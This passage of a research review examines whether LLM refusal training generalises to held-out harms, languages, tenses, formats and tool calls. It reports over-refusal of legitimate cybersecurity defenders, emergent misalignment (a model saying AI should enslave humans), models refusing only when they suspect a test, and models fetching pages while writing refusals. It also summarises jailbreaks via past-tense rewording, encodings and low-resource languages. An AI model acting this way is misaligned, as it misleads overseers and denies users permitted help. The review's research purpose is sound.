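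Low over-refusal is just as ambiguous. A developer who trains a model to answer a few hundred harmless lookalikes may have stopped it relying on a request's form and topic, or may have taught it a memorised list of requests to answer. Testing the model on new lookalikes helps to distinguish the two. After refinement, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered 93 per cent of the XSTest lookalikes that it had trained on. Among lookalikes that it hadn't trained on, it answered 94 per cent of those in OKTest and 71 per cent of those in OR-Bench. That is more than a memorised list would give, though the spread suggests that the improvement didn't reach every kind of lookalike equally.

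A model that answers every lookalike might still fail to refuse unfamiliar harmful requests, because a low score for the dog owner doesn't guarantee a high one for the fraud. The size of s can be measured only with harmful requests that share neither form nor topic with the training set. For instance, a developer could train refusal on political requests alone and then ask the model for help with a burglary.

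## Does training on one kind of harm carry over to kinds left out?

If a model trained to refuse some kinds of harm also starts refusing a kind left out of its training, it may have learned what the trained harms have in common, or it may just be refusing more requests of every sort.

In terms of the worked example, training could raise the weight on harm or, in effect, lower the threshold for refusing. Both changes make the model refuse to help with an unfamiliar fraud, but only the lower threshold makes it refuse more harmless requests. A held-out test therefore needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because refusal rates on harmful prompts alone don't show which change occurred.

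### Training on political manipulation alone

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, came close to the experiment with political requests and burglary. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda or persuasion aimed at particular groups. Their training set had about 40,000 such requests, which they generated automatically, varying the subtopic, length and kind of person asking.

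Qwen3-8B generated the refusals itself, under an extra instruction to refuse, and a guard model discarded any answer that wasn't a refusal. With one attempt per request, almost 20 per cent of the requests had no usable refusal. In a version called Escalate, the researchers retried these with stronger instructions until only 0.2 per cent remained. The requests that needed retries may well be the hardest ones, so dropping them could have skewed the training data towards easy cases.

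After four passes through the Escalate data, the model refused 84.75 per cent of new requests for political manipulation, up from 9.47 per cent. The researchers also tested it on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak (a collection of disguised harmful requests), which cover many kinds of harm besides politics. Its average rate of unsafe responses across the three fell from 26.26 per cent to 0.14 per cent. But its refusal rate on the harmless prompts in XSTest rose from 2 per cent to 74 per cent.

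Random refusals can't explain all of this. If the model had kept its old answers and replaced a random 74 per cent of them with refusals, it would still have given unsafe responses to about 6.8 per cent of the harmful prompts (26 per cent of 26.26 per cent), but it did so for only 0.14 per cent. So it refused harmful prompts more readily than XSTest's harmless ones. But the harmful prompts probably also sound worse than the XSTest prompts, and a model with no idea of harm would show the same gap if it refused anything that sounded alarming.

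Before the political training, Qwen3-8B already responded safely to about three-quarters of the harmful prompts. The new training may therefore have taught it nothing about bombs or fraud and only made it more likely to use refusals it had already learned.

### Do the extra refusals survive when over-refusal is fixed?

If the model improved on other harms because it learned a general concept of harm, most of that improvement should remain after it learns to answer harmless requests again. López-Ávila and colleagues trained several versions on the political data mixed with about 5,000 general harmless requests, with answers either from an outside collection or from Qwen3-8B itself. The table gives percentages after twelve passes through the data.

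| Training data | Political manipulation refused | Unsafe responses on the three broad tests | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.47 | 26.26 | 2.00 |
| Political refusals only | 83.59 | 0.21 | 70.00 |
| Political refusals and harmless requests (outside answers) | 79.5 | 18.5 | 13.2 |
| Political refusals and harmless requests (the model's own answers) | 76.00 | 20.56 | 3.00 |

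Political refusals hardly changed, but most of the improvement on other harms disappeared along with the over-refusal. In the last row, the rate of unsafe responses is only 5.7 percentage points below where it started. Most of what had carried over from politics to other harms seems to have been caution.

López-Ávila and colleagues quote published results for ThinkSafe, the earlier method on which they based theirs, which trains the same model on many kinds of harmful requests. With ThinkSafe, an average of 5.6 per cent of the model's responses were unsafe across the same three benchmarks, and it refused 1.2 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts. Broad training therefore reduced unsafe responses by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 6 for political training, at similarly low rates of over-refusal. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different prompts and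 settings.

There are two reasons not to dismiss the carry-over completely. First, the training penalised any departure from the original model's behaviour on the harmless examples, as well as teaching the model to answer them. The original model gave unsafe responses to a quarter of harmful prompts, so the penalty may have restored some of that behaviour directly. Second, the choice of harmless data mattered. López-Ávila and colleagues tried 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as ones about morphine in academic chemistry. These led to less over-refusal and fewer unsafe responses than the general requests with outside answers did, so some refusals of other harms can evidently survive a correction aimed at harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

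### Pairs on the same political topic

XSTest measures caution in general, but it can't show whether the model learned the distinction its political training was supposed to teach. To test that, López-Ávila and colleagues built 1,539 pairs of political prompts and kept them out of training. Both prompts in a pair concern the same event or institution, and the model should refuse only one of them. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in carrying out a 2020 refugee policy. The harmful one is a request to argue that the force's enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation.

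They then compared two versions of the model, both trained on political refusals with one attempt per request. One was also trained on about 5,000 harmless prompts from similar pairs. Adding these lowered refusals of the harmless test prompts from 32.94 to 4.16 per cent. Refusals of the harmful ones also fell, but only from 91.88 to 87.72 per cent.

Dividing the harmful rate by the harmless rate gives a measure of how selective the refusals are:

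without the harmless pair data: 91.88 / 32.94 ≈ 2.8

with it: 87.72 / 4.16 ≈ 21

The model at first refused harmful prompts about 3 times as often as harmless ones on the same topics, and later about 21 times as often. General caution can't produce a high ratio, because a model that ignored the difference between the two kinds of prompt would refuse both equally often, giving a ratio of 1. After twelve passes, the Escalate model trained only on refusals refused 95.6 per cent of the harmful prompts but also 63.6 per cent of the harmless ones, a ratio of about 1.5.

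The ratio becomes unstable when the lower rate is close to zero. If the improved model had answered 32 more of the 1,539 harmless prompts, its ratio would have doubled to 42. The gap between the two rates is steadier, and it grew from 59 to 84 percentage points. The ratio also obscures a rise in the share of harmful prompts the model failed to refuse, from about 8 to 12 per cent.

The model may have learned something other than harm from the pairs. In both example pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues print, the harmless prompt is a question and the harmful one is an instruction to argue for something, so a model could separate them by answering questions and refusing instructions to argue. The pairs are therefore less closely matched than those defined earlier, which share their form as well as their topic. It is also debatable whether criticising a border force harms anyone. López-Ávila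 and colleagues describe the boundary between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information as a choice for whoever deploys the model.

The model did not improve outside politics, as it should have if the pairs had taught a general distinction between harmful and harmless requests. When López-Ávila and colleagues added a similar set of harmless pair prompts to the version in the third row of the table, refusals of harmless political prompts fell from 53.0 to 4.6 per cent. XSTest refusals stayed at 13.2 per cent, and unsafe responses on the broad tests fell only from 18.5 to 18.2 per cent. A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, showed the same pattern. Its refusals of harmless political prompts fell from 82.0 to 28.7 per cent and those of the harmful prompts paired with them from 85.3 to 81.0 per cent, while XSTest refusals and unsafe responses on the broad tests changed by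 less than two points.

This is fairly good evidence that the correction worked only on politics. It is weaker evidence about harm, because learning to tell persuasion from information would not necessarily help a model tell theft from locksmithing.

All of these experiments concern one topic, and nearly all use one model. The versions also differ in unintended ways, because the researchers generated some of the datasets separately. They report no confidence intervals, and when they repeated three recipes with a different random seed, XSTest refusals differed by up to 8 points. Variation of that size can't explain the rise to 74 per cent or the effect of the pairs, but it could explain small differences between versions.

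### Starting from a model that refuses almost nothing

A cleaner test would start with a model that has no existing refusals for safety training to strengthen. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with the base model Mistral-7B and trained it only to be helpful, using Alpaca. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 92.1 per cent of 240 HarmBench requests.

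They then trained it on 1,000 examples. Half were ordinary helpful answers, and the other half were answers to harmful requests. These requests covered many kinds of harm in the broad versions, but only harassment or only illegal acts in the narrow ones. They tested the harassment models on chemical and biological harms and the illegal-acts models on misinformation, after removing training examples that also belonged to the tested category.

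A larger model wrote the safe answers by criticising and revising harmful ones according to a constitution, a written set of principles. Three of the four constitutions drew on schools of ethics (consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which judges them by duties; and virtue ethics), and the fourth required the model to defer to humans. The table shows percentages of harmful answers, with ranges covering all four constitutions.

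| Held-out kind of harm | Narrow training on | Before safety training | After narrow training | After broad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Harassment | 97.6 | 31.9 to 44.3 | 7.6 to 13.8 |
| Misinformation | Illegal acts | 90.7 | 13.3 to 28.9 | 3.0 to 24.1 |

Much more carried over here than in the political experiment. Training on harassment alone produced 60 to 78 per cent of the reduction in chemical and biological harm that broad training did, depending on the constitution. Training on illegal acts produced 78 to 93 per cent of the reduction in misinformation. Shared topics or vocabulary can't easily explain why 500 examples about harassment made a model far less willing to help with chemical weapons.

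The models may have just become more cautious, since a model that refused every HarmBench request would have scored perfectly. Del Pinal and colleagues included 500 helpful examples, which should have prevented the most indiscriminate refusing. But the experiments on refusal triggers showed that ordinary harmless requests do little to stop a model from refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so these models might still refuse a question about killing weeds. The held-out categories may also have been more similar to the training data than their names suggest. For instance, many illegal acts involve deceiving people, as does misinformation.

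Another result from the same experiment suggests that models trained on one kind of harm took on much of the moral outlook behind their training answers. The models trained on harassment had seen only answers to requests about harassment and ordinary helpful answers. Del Pinal and colleagues asked them whether they would endorse ethical statements that did not resemble this training data. The model trained under the consequentialist constitution agreed with 84 per cent of the utilitarian statements and 32 per cent of the deontological ones. The model trained under the deontological constitution agreed with 35 per cent of the utilitarian statements and 96 per cent of the deontological ones.

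Del Pinal and colleagues explain this with the persona selection hypothesis, according to which a language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining and later training selects one. A model playing a conscientious character would refuse to help with unfamiliar harms because such a character would. This would be broader than looking up which requests to refuse, though it might not depend on a single internal feature for harm. Alternatively, because the training answers were full of the language of duty or consequences, the models may only have learned to argue that way and applied it to the ethical statements.

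### Removing refusals for one kind of harm

Researchers can also run the test in reverse, by removing a model's refusals for one kind of harm and checking whether it still refuses the others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* by training models to make their own refusals less likely, without showing them any harmful answers.

Removing Mistral-7B's refusals for a broad category labelled "safety" also reduced its refusals in cybersecurity from 67 to 10 per cent and on religious bias from 96.5 to 39.5 per cent. Refusals of toxic prompts fell only from 100 to 96.5 per cent. A general drop in caution could also explain losses across several categories. In the same experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts fell from 51.5 to 10.5 per cent.

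Removing Mistral's cybersecurity refusals also cut its refusals in the safety category from 94 to 64 per cent, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose slightly, from 42 to 44.5 per cent. A general loss of caution would have lowered both. The two kinds of harm therefore seem to share something more specific, which could as easily be overlapping subject matter as a concept of harm. Refusals on religious bias fell by only 2 points, so whatever the two share doesn't extend equally to every category.

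### A guard model with topics removed

A guard model only labels requests, so researchers can test whether it recognises an unfamiliar harm without also testing whether it refuses to help. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) built a small guard model, with 86 million parameters, that also marks the words behind its decision. They trained one version on all of WildGuardMix, a public collection of labelled prompts, and another on the same collection without any examples from four randomly chosen risk topics.

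They report F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of flagged requests that really are unsafe) with recall R (the share of unsafe requests that the guard flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 with the topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| False information and disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
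| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Removing the examples made almost no difference on three of the four topics. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the guard learned more general signs of unsafe requests instead of memorising each topic's vocabulary.

But the removed topics were similar to some that stayed in the training data. The guard still trained on WildGuardMix's separate category for causing material harm by spreading misinformation, so disinformation was barely held out. The training data also kept cyberattacks and private information, which are closely related to fraud, and hate speech, which is closely related to violence. A guard that judged prompts by their similarity to its training examples could therefore have done well on all three removed topics.

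The test may also be easier than the scores suggest. WildGuardMix assigns risk topics only to unsafe prompts. If Islam and Surdeanu computed each score on those prompts alone, there were no safe prompts to flag wrongly, so precision would always be 1 and a guard that flagged everything would score 100. Recall would then equal F1 / (2 − F1), and the copyright result would mean that the guard's recall fell from about 77 to 45 per cent. The fully trained guard wrongly flagged only 5.6 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones, but Islam and Surdeanu don't report this figure for the guard trained with topics removed.

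### Why copyright might be different

The guard was worst at marking the relevant words in copyright requests, even when it had trained on such requests. Its F1 score on that task was 47.7, compared with 67.6 or more for every other topic. This may be because requests that violate copyright rarely sound dangerous. Someone who asks for the full text of a recent novel uses almost the same words as someone who asks for a summary.

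Whether such a request is harmful also depends on facts that the request doesn't contain. Copying out a whole novel violates copyright if the book came out last year, but not if the author died two centuries ago. A model that understood harm very well would still need to know who owns the text. Even then, it might not count copying a book as harm in the way that it counts poisoning, because the objection to copying rests on a legal rule about property. Copyright may be closer to the company policies discussed earlier, which a model has to memorise.

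Del Pinal and colleagues also had trouble with copyright, and left HarmBench's copyright items out of their tests because even their broadly trained models did badly on them. They suspect their training data lacked good copyright examples, but they also consider that the constitutions may handle copyright poorly.

The drop on copyright therefore fits both hypotheses. A guard that matched requests to topics from its training would fail because no remaining topic resembles copyright, and a guard with a concept of harm could fail because copyright violation is an unusual kind of harm. A better held-out category would be plainly harmful but mildly worded and unlike anything in the training data. Requests for help getting a confused relative to sign away her house might qualify, if the researchers removed fraud and everything close to it.

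### Emergent misalignment

The clearest evidence that narrow training can have broad effects comes from training models to do something bad. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help and answers to them. Each answer gave code that contained a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw.

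The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as intended. It also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment. They asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o judge whether the answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. It judged about 20 per cent of the trained model's answers misaligned, and none of the original model's. In some answers, the trained model said that AI should enslave humans. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent with the more capable GPT-4.1.

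In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, training on secure code didn't produce the effect, so programming examples alone are not enough. Training on the same insecure code didn't produce it either when the user had asked for that code, for example to teach a class about security. By contrast, an assistant that inserts a flaw into someone's program without telling them appears to mean harm, so they suggest that the model responded to the intent its training answers implied.

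This matters for refusals because it shows that a few thousand examples on one topic can change behaviour on many others. A likely explanation is that several kinds of bad behaviour depend on the same internal features, so training that strengthens one of these features for code strengthens it everywhere. The features don't seem to come from safety training. Betley and colleagues found the same effect in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which suggests that pretraining had already linked insecure code with other bad conduct. If pretraining also links different kinds of harmful request, refusal training on one kind could carry over to others in the same way. Betley and colleagues also cite a result in which a little further training on good examples from a different narrow domain greatly reduced the misalignment.

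Surface similarity still made a difference. Models gave misaligned answers more often when the researchers asked for replies formatted as Python code, which resembled the training data. Models trained to continue number sequences that another model had produced when told to be evil also gave misaligned answers more often as questions looked more like the training examples. In the terms of the worked example, training had put weight on both a general feature and the form of the request.

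However, the models trained on insecure code generally still refused explicit requests for harmful help. For comparison, Betley and colleagues trained other models to stop refusing, and these complied with harmful requests but didn't become broadly misaligned. A model's general conduct and its refusals can therefore change separately. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can change a model's general features, but training on refusals may not change the same ones.

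The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also limits what we can learn from the refusal experiments. Betley and colleagues found the effect nearly absent in weaker models, and other researchers they cite found that it grows with size in most model families. None of the refusal experiments in this section used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so they may underestimate how far refusals carry over in the much larger models that most people use.

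## Does refusal hold in unfamiliar forms, languages and tasks?

A harmful request can be new to a model because it involves a kind of harm that training left out, or because it presents a familiar harm in a form that no training example had, such as another language or a task for a web-browsing agent.

In the worked example, the trained poisoning request scored s² + 2 and the unseen fraud request scored s². The same poisoning request in a new form would lose only the 1 point that its form contributed, so it would score s² + 1. Refusal should therefore hold better when a request takes a new form than when it involves a new kind of harm.

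This can fail if the model detects the harm less well in the new form, which makes s smaller, or if the new form already has a negative weight because the model has learned to answer many harmless requests of that form. So when refusals fail, we need to know whether the model missed the harm or detected it and complied anyway. In some fields it is also unclear whether the model should have refused.

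### Skills reach further than refusals

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt named this problem "mismatched generalization" in *Jailbroken* (2023). It occurs when a model learned in pretraining to handle a kind of input that its safety training data doesn't cover, so it can follow the request but hasn't been trained to refuse it. For example, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused to say which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign, but answered when the same question was written in a computer encoding.

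Wei and colleagues also tested 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's searches for unsafe behaviour. Disguises based on mismatched generalization, or on conflicts between safety and following instructions, got harmful answers to all of them. Unfamiliar harms can't explain these failures, because the companies had used such requests to guide their safety training. The researchers did not expect larger models to solve the problem, because a model that learns more in pretraining can read more forms of request, and safety training has to cover those too.

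Nobody outside the developer knows how much of each real language or encoding a model saw in training. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, avoided this problem by inventing a text format, with a fixed rule for converting ordinary text into it and back. Llama3-8B-Instruct could not use the format at first. They trained the model on harmless examples in the new format, then tested it in both the new format and ordinary text, with 100 items per test. The table gives the results as percentages.

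| Test | Ordinary text | Invented format |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions answered correctly | 42.3 | 41.7 |
| Science questions answered correctly | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| School maths problems answered correctly | 67.0 | 64.3 |
| Harmful requests given unsafe answers | 1.7 | 40.3 |

In the new format, the model kept almost all of its skills but only some of its refusals. The extra training had not simply erased the refusals, because the model still refused harmful requests in ordinary text. It had never seen a refusal in the new format, yet it gave no unsafe answer to about 60 per cent of the harmful requests there. Some of those responses may have been muddled rather than refusals, but a model that looked up requests by their surface wording should have refused almost none.

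Li and colleagues found the same gap in commercial models that learned the format from examples in the prompt rather than through retraining. Unsafe answers rose from 2.3 to 43.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and from 0 to 12.0 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The examples seem to have included some harmful ones, so the new format may not explain the whole increase. When Li and colleagues made a tenth of Llama's training examples harmful, its unsafe answers in the new format rose to 67.7 per cent.

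Other trained behaviour also got worse. In the new format, Gemini 3 Flash chose stereotyped answers 15.7 per cent of the time, up from 2.0, and sided with the user's opinion 68.7 per cent of the time, up from 52.0. This suggests that behaviour taught after pretraining carries over less well in general, not only where harm is involved. Li and colleagues leave open whether the models convert the format internally into something like ordinary text. If they do, harm should be as easy to detect as it is in English, and the failure comes after the conversion.

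### A change of tense

A model that refuses a harmful request may answer it when it is reworded as a question about the past. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a model reword 100 harmful requests this way, up to 20 times each, and counted a failure if any rewording got an unsafe answer. GPT-4o failed on 1 per cent of the direct requests and 88 per cent of the reworded ones. With only one rewording per request, it failed on 57 per cent. A second, stricter judge model put the 88 per cent figure at 65 per cent.

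Questions about the future got past refusal less often, 61 per cent of the time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that training data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models may treat questions about the past as less harmful. The first explanation would involve matching requests to training examples, while the second would involve a judgement about harm. That judgement would be fairly sensible, since many people who ask how something was done are curious about history, but it goes wrong when the answer would be just as useful to somebody who wants to do the same thing today.

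Results from OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, give some support to the second explanation. Summaries of their reasoning show that, in successful attacks, the models acknowledged that the request might be harmful but often answered because it was about history. They seem to have recognised harm and complied anyway, although many of the answers were too general to be much use.

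Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried a correction. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations and on refusals of 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, then tested it on the other 50.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Failures on past-tense requests (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74 | 3 |
| 2 per cent | 24 | 6 |
| 5 per cent | 0 | 22 |
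| 10 per cent | 2 | 32 |
| 30 per cent | 0 | 61 |

The correction worked on requests that were not in the corrective data, so the model had learned more than a list of 50 requests. But the task was easy, because the model already refused the direct versions of the test requests and only had to extend those refusals to another tense. Some of the improvement also came from greater caution, since the model refused more of the harmless requests on the same topics.

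Results from later models suggest that developers close such gaps one form at a time. *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (Hajizadeh, 2026) tested two small GPT-5-family models on 50 harmful requests. Both models refused all 50 in a related form that worked on GPT-4o 58 per cent of the time. In another form, they gave harmful answers to about half, though the test may overstate this rate. *PAST2HARM* (2026) still finds a gap between tenses in models that generate images.

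### Languages

Refusals now hold fairly well across widely used languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 recent models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, scoring each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for partial help and 0 for full compliance. Two of the models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.00, but only because separate filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. For the other 12, the average score across all four languages was 0.03 below the English score. Because that average includes English, the gap between English and the other three languages was about 0.04.

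The gap is much larger in languages with little training text. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) paired each of 385 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection released in 2023, with a harmless request of the same length and structure. They translated the pairs into 18 languages, which they grouped into four tiers by how much training text exists. The first tier includes English, Spanish and Chinese, the second Arabic and Korean, the third Turkish and Hindi, and the fourth Yoruba and Zulu.

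When harmful requests were translated but not otherwise altered, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8 per cent of them in the first tier and nearly 80 per cent in the fourth. In the fourth tier, Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse about 55 per cent and Aya-Expanse-8B about 35 per cent. Ifebi and colleagues also altered the language of the requests in three other ways. The table shows the percentage of combinations of language and alteration in which each model mostly refused.

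| Model | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 75 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80 | 88 | 50 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 75 | 75 | 31 |

Refusals dropped sharply between the second and third tiers instead of fading gradually.

The failure rates probably overstate how much harmful help the models gave. After discarding answers that were very short, garbled or in the wrong language, Ifebi and colleagues counted every remaining answer as a failure unless a guard model labeled it a refusal. A fluent but irrelevant reply to a misunderstood request would therefore count as a failure. This overcounting is probably worst in the fourth tier, where the models understand least.

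To test whether the models had detected the harm, Ifebi and colleagues trained a probe for each language to separate the harmful requests from their harmless partners. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC was at least 0.85 in the first three tiers, but close to 0.5 in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu. So in the third tier, the models generally had information that marked the requests as harmful and often complied anyway, while in the weakest languages they seem not to have detected the harm.

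The evidence for the third tier is weaker than it looks. Each probe was trained on one language, so a probe that succeeds in Hindi may detect a different feature from the English probe, or only the phrases that distinguish each request from its partner. In the fourth tier, the directions that separated harmful from harmless requests were almost at right angles to the English ones, as unrelated directions usually are. All three models are also far smaller than the leading assistants, which have probably learned these languages better.

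### Tool use

Agents write replies and also call outside tools. Most safety training teaches a model to refuse in words, so withholding a tool call is a new form of refusal. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models (3 to 12 billion parameters) a tool for fetching web pages. They sent the models 296 harmful requests based on HarmBench, each with the address of a relevant page. For comparison, they asked the models to summarise the same pages.

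The models fetched the page for at least 95 per cent of the requests for summaries. For the harmful requests, the rate ranged from 7.8 per cent for Mistral-7B to 89.9 per cent for Mistral-Nemo-12B. After fetching a page, the models gave a harmful answer 74.5 per cent of the time on average. Mistral-7B was still unsafe despite its low rate, because it answered from memory instead. Overall, 67.2 per cent of its answers were harmful, compared with an average of 55.5 per cent across all seven models.

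When models fetched a page for a harmful request, they also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6 per cent of the time. The models had evidently identified these requests as ones to refuse, but made the tool call anyway. Fetching a page is not harmful in itself, and the written refusals may have come from learning which requests to refuse rather than from a concept of harm. But a developer who read only the text would have thought that the model had declined.

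Nawal and colleagues also examined which part of a request mattered most by splitting 147 requests into a topic, an action and a level of detail, then replacing or removing each part. Neutralising an action such as "explain how to produce" raised the rate at which models fetched pages by 19 percentage points on average. Neutralising the topic raised it by 8 points, and removing the detail raised it by 7. When the user had a protective or educational purpose, six of the seven models fetched pages on the same harmful topics at least 99.7 per cent of the time.

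This is evidence against lookup by topic, at least for tool calls, because the models responded more to the requested action than to the subject. Vocabulary could still explain part of the result, since neutralising the action also removes telltale verbs. The effect of the action also varied widely, from a 40-point rise in fetching for one model to a 6-point fall for Mistral-7B.

Refusals that a model learns in conversation can also carry over to tools. Nawal and colleagues trained each model on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none of which included tool calls. Three of the seven models then fetched pages for fewer harmful requests, with drops of 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, and still fetched at least 94.9 per cent of the pages they were asked to summarise. The other four lost some or all of their ability to use the tool properly. The summary requests don't sound harmful,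 so they are a weak test of whether the three models became too cautious. These models might now refuse to fetch a page on a dangerous topic for a teacher.

### Cybersecurity

People who defend computer networks need to know how attacks work, just as attackers do. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests that students had typed while defending live systems in a US national competition. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B) refused 12.2 per cent of them, a figure that includes vague and evasive answers.

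The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of the rest. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning. But they sorted real requests by keyword instead of rewording the same ones, so the requests with attack vocabulary may also have involved riskier tasks.

In a second, better-controlled comparison, the models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students mentioned that they were authorised or were on the defending team, and 13.7 per cent when researchers reworded those requests to remove the mention. The tasks were the same, so the evidence of good intent had made refusal more likely. The models may have learned that people who claim permission are often lying, which would be a reasonable inference about some users but was wrong about these students.

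The right answer often depends on policy, so these failures don't show that the models lacked a concept of harm. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that broad topic bans lead to inconsistent decisions and obstruct defenders. They propose weighing how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how risky and technically complex that attack is, how much the answer would help defenders and how often legitimate users need it. Two developers could weigh these factors differently even if both knew exactly what the consequences would be.

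Refusal rates also vary widely on tasks that are plainly cyberattacks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that GPT-5 refused 6 per cent of attempts, GPT-5.1 33 per cent and GPT-5.4 56 per cent, while Claude Opus 4 refused none and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 10 per cent. All of these models know a great deal about hacking, so the differences probably depend more on what each developer trained its model to refuse than on how well the model recognises an attack.

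A model can detect that a request is clearly harmful and still comply. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined three code-writing models after training on harmful data had removed most of their refusals. Probes still separated 300 harmful cybersecurity requests from 300 harmless ones with an AUC above 0.97 in the later layers. The researchers trained new probes on the damaged models, so the result shows that the models still encoded the difference between the two kinds of request, but not that the original safety mechanism had survived.

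### What counts as a new request

Most of these experiments used familiar harms. The tests with Minionese and the invented text format both took their requests from AdvBench, which had been public for three years. Familiar harms are useful for testing unfamiliar forms, because a failure to refuse can't be blamed on the harm being new to the model. But they can't show whether a model would refuse to help with harms that nobody had thought of.

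Whether a request is new depends on which training examples it is compared with and how similarity is measured. Stealing the weights of an AI model is a recent crime, but it closely resembles stealing any other trade secret. Outsiders can rarely judge how close a test request is to undisclosed training data. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that SORRY-Bench could enter the training data of later models, and suggest keeping part of such a benchmark private.

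Models may also treat an odd request as a possible test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) quotes reasoning in which a model considered that the user might be checking whether it would produce misleading content, and decided to refuse. A model that refuses when it detects a possible test might not refuse in ordinary use.

There seems to be no published test of whether models refuse invented harms, or harms that arose after their training data ended. AIR-BENCH Live comes closest. Its software monitors new laws and policies, and it has added 21 categories from rules published between 2024 and 2026, including theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks. But Naphade gives no separate score for the new categories, and people had written about many of these dangers long before governments regulated them. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) studies how well models detect newly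 coined toxic words in Chinese, which it calls a neglected question, but detecting an insult is different from refusing a harmful request.

Invented words could solve part of the problem, because training data can't contain a word that didn't exist yet. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), a study of how models handle counterfactual medical evidence, uses nonsense words and the names of known poisons as test material. A test for a concept of harm would need an invented word that stands for something dangerous, and the danger would have to follow from facts given in the prompt.

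For example, a prompt could describe an imaginary plant called tovril, whose pollen blinds people when warm and smells of lemon when cold. The user would then ask for a friendly note persuading a neighbour to keep the plant either on the radiator or in a cold porch. In half of the prompts, cold pollen would blind people and warm pollen would smell of lemon.

| Description | Note recommends the radiator | Note recommends the cold porch |
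|---|---|---|
| Warm pollen blinds people | Harmful | Harmless |
| Cold pollen blinds people | Harmless | Harmful |

The model can't tell from any single word whether to refuse, because every prompt mentions blindness, and requests involving the radiator and the porch are each harmful in half of the cases. It has to combine the description with the request. The policy is also clear, since almost nobody would want an assistant to help blind a neighbour.

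The tester would separately ask the model what would happen to the neighbour, and keep only the sets of four prompts for which it answers correctly every time. The result would then be the difference between two refusal rates:

D = P(refuse | harmful) − P(refuse | harmless)

D would be 0 for a model that refused every strange prompt and also for a model that refused nothing. It would be close to 1 for a model that refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones. A low D wouldn't show whether the model lacked a concept of harm or had one but didn't use it in deciding what to refuse. The tester would also need to keep the prompts private and write new ones for each generation of models.

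Such a test would still use a familiar injury with an unfamiliar cause. A test can hardly go further, because an outcome unconnected to anything people already care about would not count as harm.

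## Does a single refusal direction mean a single idea of harm?

Behavioural tests can't settle whether a model has a concept of harm that it doesn't use. In many chat models, a single direction in the activations controls refusal. This is the best-known result from studying the insides of chat models, and it seems at first to be evidence for such a concept.

Arditi and colleagues found this refusal direction in 13 models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Ablating it in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 cut refusals of harmful requests from 95 to 1 per cent, counting responses as refusals if they contained stock refusal phrases. When the researchers steered one model along the direction and asked about the health benefits of yoga, the model declined and warned that yoga can cause serious injury.

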